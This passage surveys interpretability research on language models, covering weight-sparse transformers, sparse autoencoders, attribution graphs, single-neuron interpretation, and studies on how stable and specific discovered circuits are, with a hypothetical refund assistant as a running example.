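Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then use only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

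The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the network at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted text about as well overall. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

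The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and each connection is a single weight. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, by contrast, each node is an entire attention head.

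Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause an error, and the full model did close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. For someone assessing reliability, this result is more useful than the circuit's small size because it identifies a condition under which the model fails and explains why.

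Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics chips process scattered zeros inefficiently. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero also makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect to train frontier models this way. As a preliminary alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

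In 2026, Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* largely reproduced the smaller circuits from this work but found evidence that the pruning method can misrepresent what the model does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. It explains single weights rather than single tasks, which worked for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models and for far fewer in dense ones.

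In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. Keeping only 11 neurons retains 95 per cent of that probability, though removing those 11 still leaves about 20 per cent of it. On 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and one prompt needed more than 50. This kind of sparsity also uses parameters less efficiently, since a dense model with MLP blocks one-eighth as wide predicted text equally well.

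### From a circuit to the model's behaviour

A successful circuit experiment, unlike a probe, shows that certain components cause most of a behaviour, on the chosen prompts and by the chosen measure. The experiments on brackets and repeated names are good examples of what researchers can do with this method.

The claim depends on how the researchers corrupt the prompts. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the model has to remember whether a variable in a program is a string or a set. The variable's name is the same in both prompts of each pair, so patching between them can't detect the components that carry the name, even though the model needs them. This is one reason Gao and colleagues preferred to replace activations with averages.

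The choice of measure matters just as much. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small preferred "Mary" to "John" 99.3 per cent of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent on the indirect-object task. The second figure is probably lower because a prompt counts as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other token, not just the other name. A model can therefore contain a well-studied circuit for a task and still get a fifth of the prompts wrong. The circuit explains how the model tends to produce the right answer, and researchers have to investigate the wrong answers separately.

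Researchers can't assume that circuits for individual skills explain how a model combines them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to write single steps of formal proofs. Some steps used one rule of logic and others combined several. The circuits for the combined steps included components that weren't in any of the corresponding single-rule circuits. When they ablated these extra components in a sparse model, its accuracy on combined steps fell, but it could still apply the rules separately.

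The refund assistant's model also has to combine rules. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit that compares the purchase date with the deadline and another that detects whether the item is broken. If the policy gives broken items an extra month, the model has to use both facts, perhaps through components in neither circuit. She could look for those components by patching activations on prompts about late returns of broken items. To measure how often the model decides wrongly, she would still have to run it on a large sample of the shop's requests and count the errors.

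## Features and attribution graphs

Suppose the researcher finds that an MLP block in layer 20 matters to the model's decisions about late returns of broken items. The researcher could then look at the text that activates each of the block's neurons, though there may be ten thousand or more. Researchers tried this early on, and the results discouraged most of them.

### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

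A single neuron often contributes to many concepts, and the usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues explored in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network benefits from representing far more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction that involves many neurons at once. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 stand for "dog", while 1 and 0.5 stand for "apple", so neither neuron means much alone. However, if "dog" and "heart" are both active, their combined activations may look like "apple".

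Such collisions should be less common in a real network, because most concepts are absent from most text. Large spaces also have room for many directions that barely overlap. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, so the space can hold far more than 1,000 such directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

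If concepts are directions and only a few are active at once, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might be able to recover them. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e) \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss:

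$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. (Researchers usually fix the length of each feature's direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making $f$ tiny and $W_d$ huge.)

A small example has two activations and three features. The features' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same directions, the biases are zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

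| Concepts present | $h$ | Before ReLU | $f$ | $\hat{h}$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| First and second, each at strength 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

The SAE recovers a concept exactly when it is the only one present. When two are present, the right features activate, but each at half its true strength, because their directions overlap. Researchers hope that sparse features will match human concepts, but the loss doesn't measure this, so they check by reading the passages that activate each feature most.

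Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. A year later Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) describes features for cities, chemical elements and function calls in code. The researchers also found features for Alcatraz and the film "Vertigo" near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They found millions of features but had no estimate of how many existed, and thought extracting them all might take more computation than training the model had.

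### How an attribution graph works

An SAE lists the features present at one point in the network but doesn't show how the network computed them. Researchers therefore developed transcoders, which have the same structure as SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. A transcoder's sparse features thus stand in for the block's neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this idea in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

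$$\hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_d^{k \to \ell} f_k$$

Here $\hat{m}_\ell$ is the predicted output of the MLP block in layer $\ell$, and $f_k$ is the list of features that read from layer $k$. A concept that the original network passes through several MLP blocks can then appear as one feature instead of several near-copies. Researchers replace all the MLP blocks with these predictions to get a "replacement model", whose parts are features and attention heads.

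The replacement model makes errors, so for each prompt the researchers build a corrected version in two steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalisation factors, which they then hold fixed.
2. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. These "error nodes" make the corrected version give exactly the original output on this prompt.

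With the attention weights fixed, the influence of one feature on another is linear. If feature $s$ has activation $f_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct routes from it to feature $t$, then the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The edge weights into a feature, plus its bias, add up to its value before the nonlinearity. In an invented example, a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 1.2 from a feature for naming a capital, 0.5 directly from "Dallas" and 0.3 from error nodes. The edges total 4.0, and half of that comes from the "Texas" feature.

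The full graph contains the words of the prompt, all the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. This is too much to read, so an algorithm removes the nodes with little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove about 90% of the nodes while losing only about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Someone then has to label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

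### Findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Because a graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested these hypotheses by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

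In one example, researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". To test whether the model had instead memorised the answer as a single association, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they used features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". So the model does take the intermediate step, although the graph also contained a weaker direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

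Another prompt was the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The features at the line break therefore influenced the earlier words of the second line as well as the last one, and Lindsey and colleagues call this planning.

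For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. When the researchers swapped this feature for one that responds to two numbers ending in 9, the last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A shop's refund assistant, asked to explain a calculation, may likewise give a plausible description of a method it didn't use.

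The finding about unfamiliar names bears most directly on reliability. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, but for an invented Michael Batkin it answered that it didn't know. In conversations with a user, features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers activated the features for known answers on the Batkin prompt, the model answered that he played chess. The same mechanism can also produce false answers without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the familiar name suppressed the default refusal even though the model lacked the specific fact.

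Rabanser and colleagues would count this as a failure of predictability. Based on the graph, testers could look for more cases by asking about things the model is familiar with but doesn't know in detail. At the shop, they might ask about an obscure warranty on a famous brand of headphones.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

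The replacement model is also only a rough copy of the original. Without the corrections for a particular prompt, the best version in *Circuit Tracing* chose the same next token as the original about half the time, so it could not stand in for the original even to write a short reply. The error nodes correct the difference by definition, but they have no interpretation. If much of the influence on an answer flows through them, the graph leaves much of the answer unexplained.

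Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but it also can't explain why the attention head attended to the first word. For example, the refund assistant's prompt might contain one deadline for headphones and another for kettles. If the model applied the kettle deadline to a headphone refund, the graph could trace that number to the decision without explaining why the model attended to the wrong line.

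The interventions are stronger evidence than the graphs because they change the original model. But researchers often have to push a feature well outside its normal range to get a clear effect. An experiment like this shows that the feature can change the answer. It is weaker evidence about how much the feature contributed on the unmodified prompt.

Each attribution graph covers only one token of one reply, and a person may need hours to interpret it. A shop that handles thousands of requests a week could examine a few surprising refunds this way, but not a representative sample.

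### Features that split, vanish or change

All of these graphs depend on the dictionary of features, and two researchers can easily get different dictionaries. If one of them trains an SAE with more features, a general feature may split into narrower ones. A small dictionary might have a single feature for refunds, while a larger one has separate features for refunds over broken goods, late parcels and duplicate charges. Both dictionaries could be useful, but suppressing "the refund feature" would be a different experiment in each.

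Feature absorption is more troublesome because a feature can look reliable and still have arbitrary gaps. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues studied features that seemed to detect words starting with a given letter. A feature for words starting with "s" failed to activate on "short" because the SAE had a separate feature for "short" that also encoded its first letter. The training objective rewards this because using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. Similarly, a "fraud" feature monitored in the refund assistant might activate on most suspicious messages but not on those about gift cards, because a gift-card feature had absorbed that case.

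Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from the same model, Llama 3 8B, and changed only the random seed. With about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only about 30 per cent were common to different runs. The rest may still be meaningful, since two maps of a city can mark different streets and both be accurate, but the result makes it hard to treat a dictionary as the list of units the network uses. Barez and colleagues include this instability among the main failures of SAEs, along with duplicated features and "dead" ones that never activate. Researchers have even extracted interpretable-looking features from networks with random weights.

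### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful for practical tasks, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a discouraging test. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. They compared a plain linear probe on the activations with probes that could use only SAE features, testing both on data unlike the training set, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

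The plain probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. A probe that combined about twenty features fit it well but did clearly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. Plain probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

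In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which a dictionary of ready-made concepts ought to help, such as very few training examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did best on some datasets. To test whether this was useful in practice, the researchers simulated someone who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. Adding SAE probes to the choices gave no consistent improvement. SAEs also looked promising for spotting mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but the researchers found simple methods that did about as well.

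Steering has produced similar results. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the field's methods, cites AxBench, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts. SAEs did worse on it than even simple baselines.

In all of these comparisons, the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and could collect labelled examples of it. If the shop wants to flag angry customers, it should train a plain probe or run a classifier on the text. The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they can find things nobody thought to label. Anthropic still uses their features when it examines models before release. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says that by 2024 and 2025 the early optimism had turned to confusion, and that researchers gave up hope of finding one technique that would explain everything.

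### Concepts that a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in a study of "verbalizable representations", published in July 2026. Instead of training a dictionary, they started from the words that a model can produce and looked for the directions that lead to them. Astral Codex Ten describes the method, the Jacobian lens, as a kind of derivative. For a token $v$ and a layer $\ell$, it calculates which small change to the residual stream would most increase the token's logit, and averages the result over many prompts:

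$$j_v = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_v}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The averaging matters because a single prompt can link two concepts that have no general connection. For example, in a text by a British writer about the Napoleonic Wars, "enemy" makes "France" more likely. Over a thousand prompts, such coincidental links should mostly cancel out.

The researchers call the space of these directions the J-space. In one test, they asked Claude which currency is used in the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. "France" became active in the J-space even though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "China", Claude gave an answer that fitted China. This test uses the same logic as the Dallas experiment, but without a learned dictionary that depends on a random seed.

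In other tests, researchers asked Claude what it was thinking about, and it named concepts that were active in its J-space. When they inserted a concept there, Claude named that one. When they told Claude to think about a topic but not mention it, the concept also became active. Astral Codex Ten compares the J-space to "access consciousness", the part of human thought that people can report in words, but adds that this doesn't imply that Claude has experiences.

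These results can be reconciled with the arithmetic example, in which the model misdescribed its own method, if a model can report some of its intermediate concepts but not the procedures that operate on them. In the refund assistant, "expired" or "fraud" might appear in the J-space before the model writes its decision, which would help anyone investigating a mistake. But the method identifies directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, so it might miss a rule that approves refunds without using those directions.

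### Cammarata's case for single neurons

This work on dictionaries assumed that neurons were unreadable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. Cammarata works at the interpretability startup Goodfire and was one of the researchers who first presented the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1.

Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron was misread. It responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

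Cammarata also tested a prediction of superposition. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should contain stranger mixtures. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller networks instead covered broader concepts. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, for example, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. With a better architecture but the same size and training data as the original, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

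Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

His evidence for language models is more preliminary. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to sea voyages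 in general and to steam engines.

The reported share of neurons that Cammarata can interpret has risen sharply since 2023, but the tools and the standard for success have also changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the essay a solid contribution but says that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, which also involves two different models, doesn't compare like with like.

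Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. An ingenious enough person can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so explanations are better when someone can check them independently. For example, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr" and also, apparently at random, to strings of encoded text in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found that they contained words beginning with "pr".

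MIT Technology Review's report on the debate, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises, includes harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent don't directly contradict each other, because someone can label most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together.

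In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that their activations can be predicted. The sparsity test keeps only the most active neurons for each token and sets the rest to zero. In one Qwen model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons available in each layer raised the loss by 2.9 per cent.

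inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a short pseudonymous post, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token was about twenty times as high. Someone who wants to explain one decision therefore has more active neurons to account for in a large model, even if each of them is easier to describe.

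Nanda's other objection would apply even if Cammarata's percentages are right. As Hindustan Times reports it, understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, because the neuron may do something different when combined with others. In the refund assistant's model, a neuron that researchers label "late return" might fit its label in every example they read. Combined with a neuron that responds to birthdays, it might still push the model towards approving the refund. A layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs to check.

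## Repeat tests of circuit explanations

Researchers can test a circuit explanation by repeating the search that produced it with one thing changed, which is more practical than checking 50 million pairs of neurons by hand. For example, after finding a circuit for refund decisions, they can search again with new prompts, a different ablation or a different algorithm. They can also find the circuit for an unrelated task and check whether it differs from the first. Researchers ran several large tests of this kind in 2026, and the circuits did worse than one would expect from their faithfulness scores.

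### Scores that depend on the ablation

The early doubts were about scoring. *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that a circuit's faithfulness score is sensitive to how researchers ablate the rest of the network, so the score reflects their choices as well as the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises other work from 2024, which found that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour) and necessity (removing the circuit destroys the behaviour).

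One easily overlooked choice is which connections the test keeps. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B, but not the one to head C. A strict test keeps only the connection to head B, while a lenient test keeps everything head A sends out, because head A is in the circuit. Most circuit studies use the lenient version, according to Makou and colleagues, who compared the two on a copying task in Pythia, a family of open models. They tested the connections shared by every circuit they had found for the task and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under the lenient test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. Readers therefore need to know which test produced a high faithfulness score.

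### One circuit for every task

A circuit can score well on both sufficiency and necessity and still reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposed two further requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one example to the next, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

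They tested five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary and John task, questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find circuits and another 200 to test them. They scored every attention head and MLP block on each example with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier, and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contained the components that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits.

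Reuse measures consistency. It is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they ablated circuits and recorded the loss of accuracy. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when someone ablates task $B$'s circuit, then

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

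For example, suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 40 points on average. The gap is 20 points. A gap of zero means that ablating the other tasks' circuits does just as much damage on average.

They repeated everything with single MLP neurons in place of whole components, and with relevance patching (RelP), a second search method that calculates the gradients differently.

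| Parts of the circuit | Search method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits are consistent but hardly specific, and the neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Component circuits lack specificity partly because a model has so few MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for a single addition problem had 24 components, of which an average of 23.7 were MLP blocks, and the whole model has only 26 MLP blocks. Ablating such a circuit disables most of them, which helps explain why performance on the science questions also falls.

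Li and Subramani also suggest a more charitable interpretation, that models may reuse general-purpose machinery for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. A finding that such a component matters for refund decisions could be true, but it would explain little about how the model makes those decisions, because the model uses the same component for many other tasks.

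Ablating only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked usually reduced accuracy on the other tasks as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception, as its exclusive components accounted for 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks.

In consistency and specificity, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them. On the Mary and John task, the model still got every answer right after they ablated the 256 features that at least half of the prompts shared. But ablating each prompt's own most important features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Similarly, a circuit averaged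 over hundreds of refund requests could describe what the requests have in common but miss how the model decides them.

These results barely changed when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. Changing the search method made a much bigger difference. The researchers measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of parts found in at least one of them. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Judging mechanisms by overlap would therefore make EAP-IG's circuits for addition and school science seem more alike than the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for addition.

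The study tested only small models, on tasks that don't require several steps. Larger models might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

An overlap of 0.23 would be alarming if it meant that each circuit described a different computation. Makou and colleagues tested whether low overlap has to mean this. In their copying task, the model reads a series of unrelated words, then the start of the same series again, and must continue it. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed condition that followed natural frequencies. They then ran the pruning algorithm ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models. This produced 75 circuits, each of which outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

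The search was very unstable. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections from the same frequency band appeared in all three runs. Yet a circuit from one run worked about as well on another run's prompts, with average accuracies across the five models between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of the original.

The circuits also differed slightly by frequency band. To test whether the model copies rare and common words in different ways, the researchers took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit and added them to the core common to all bands. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the connections' own band and by 73 points on the others, so the connections helped almost as much with words outside their band. The gap was larger when the researchers replaced activations with averages, which gave gains of 14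 and 9 points, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". They attribute it to networks having redundant routes to the same result, so that an algorithm that removes connections one at a time keeps whichever route it happens not to have cut. Researchers had already shown in toy networks that many different circuits can fit the same behaviour. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

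To check whether the earlier tests were sensitive enough to detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant that the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the earlier tests detected this difference.

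Prompts that look like one task can also involve mechanisms that really are different. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes an experiment on 32 variants of four familiar tasks, with changes to sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, comparing 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did.

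One of the tasks gives the model a list of objects in boxes and asks which object is in which box. A circuit for questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A refund policy often contains a similar list, with a deadline for each type of product. A circuit that a researcher finds when headphones are at the top of the list may not explain what the model does when headphones are near the bottom.

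The same researchers gave evidence that one faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms, partly by mixing arithmetic problems with box questions. The circuit for the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuits for each task alone scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task.

In both studies, overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits are interchangeable. In the Pythia experiment, circuits with an overlap of about 0.37 were largely interchangeable. In the 136 comparisons, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is much more informative, though circuit size can affect the result. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on more common words, while circuits from the two more common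 bands scored 72 per cent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. Size can't explain the one-way results for the task variants, because those circuits all had the same number of connections within each model.

As a remedy, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* proposes sorting examples into groups before searching for circuits. This works best where the differences are largest. The automatic grouping mostly separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. For the other pairs, the circuits it produced were not consistently better structured than circuits from random groups. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for a separate circuit for each question, including general-knowledge questions. This avoids mixing mechanisms, but a circuit for one question doesn't show how the model answers others.

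### A stable circuit with a narrow range

Some circuits stay the same from search to search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models distinguish people from things. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". For each prompt, the researchers compared the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people with that of a similar number of nouns for things.

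One study used EAP-IG on four models and kept the smallest circuit in each with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Repeating the search on three different samples of prompts produced circuits that overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. Random sets of connections were useless. Removing just the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, and a new search that excluded the original circuit found no strong backup circuit.

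That is a better record than most circuits have, but all three samples came from the same sentence template. The researchers then tested the circuit on sentences from another dataset, sentences with proper names in place of common nouns, and sentences with both changes. The table shows how often the circuit alone made the right choice.

| Model | New sentences | Proper names | Both changes | Full model with both changes |
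|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

The full models handled both changes well, so they must have used parts that the original circuits left out. Punzo and colleagues therefore say they found a circuit for animacy, not *the* circuit. Qwen's circuit, which failed on new sentences alone, was by far the smallest, with 1.74 per cent of the model's connections compared with 7 to 13 per cent for the others.

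For judging reliability, the choice of prompts matters even more. Like most circuit researchers, Punzo and colleagues kept only the prompt pairs that the model handled correctly, between 45 and 50 per cent of the total. They acknowledge that the circuit doesn't explain the model's failures.

### Backup heads and collateral damage

Repeating a search doesn't correct an error that the method produces every time. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the name mover heads look unimportant when researchers disable them, because the backup heads take over. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show in *Slaying the Hydra* that standard patching therefore wrongly ranks the backups (0.74) above the name movers (0.14). When the researchers patched each group while holding some later components at their usual values, to stop those components from compensating, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups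 0.60.

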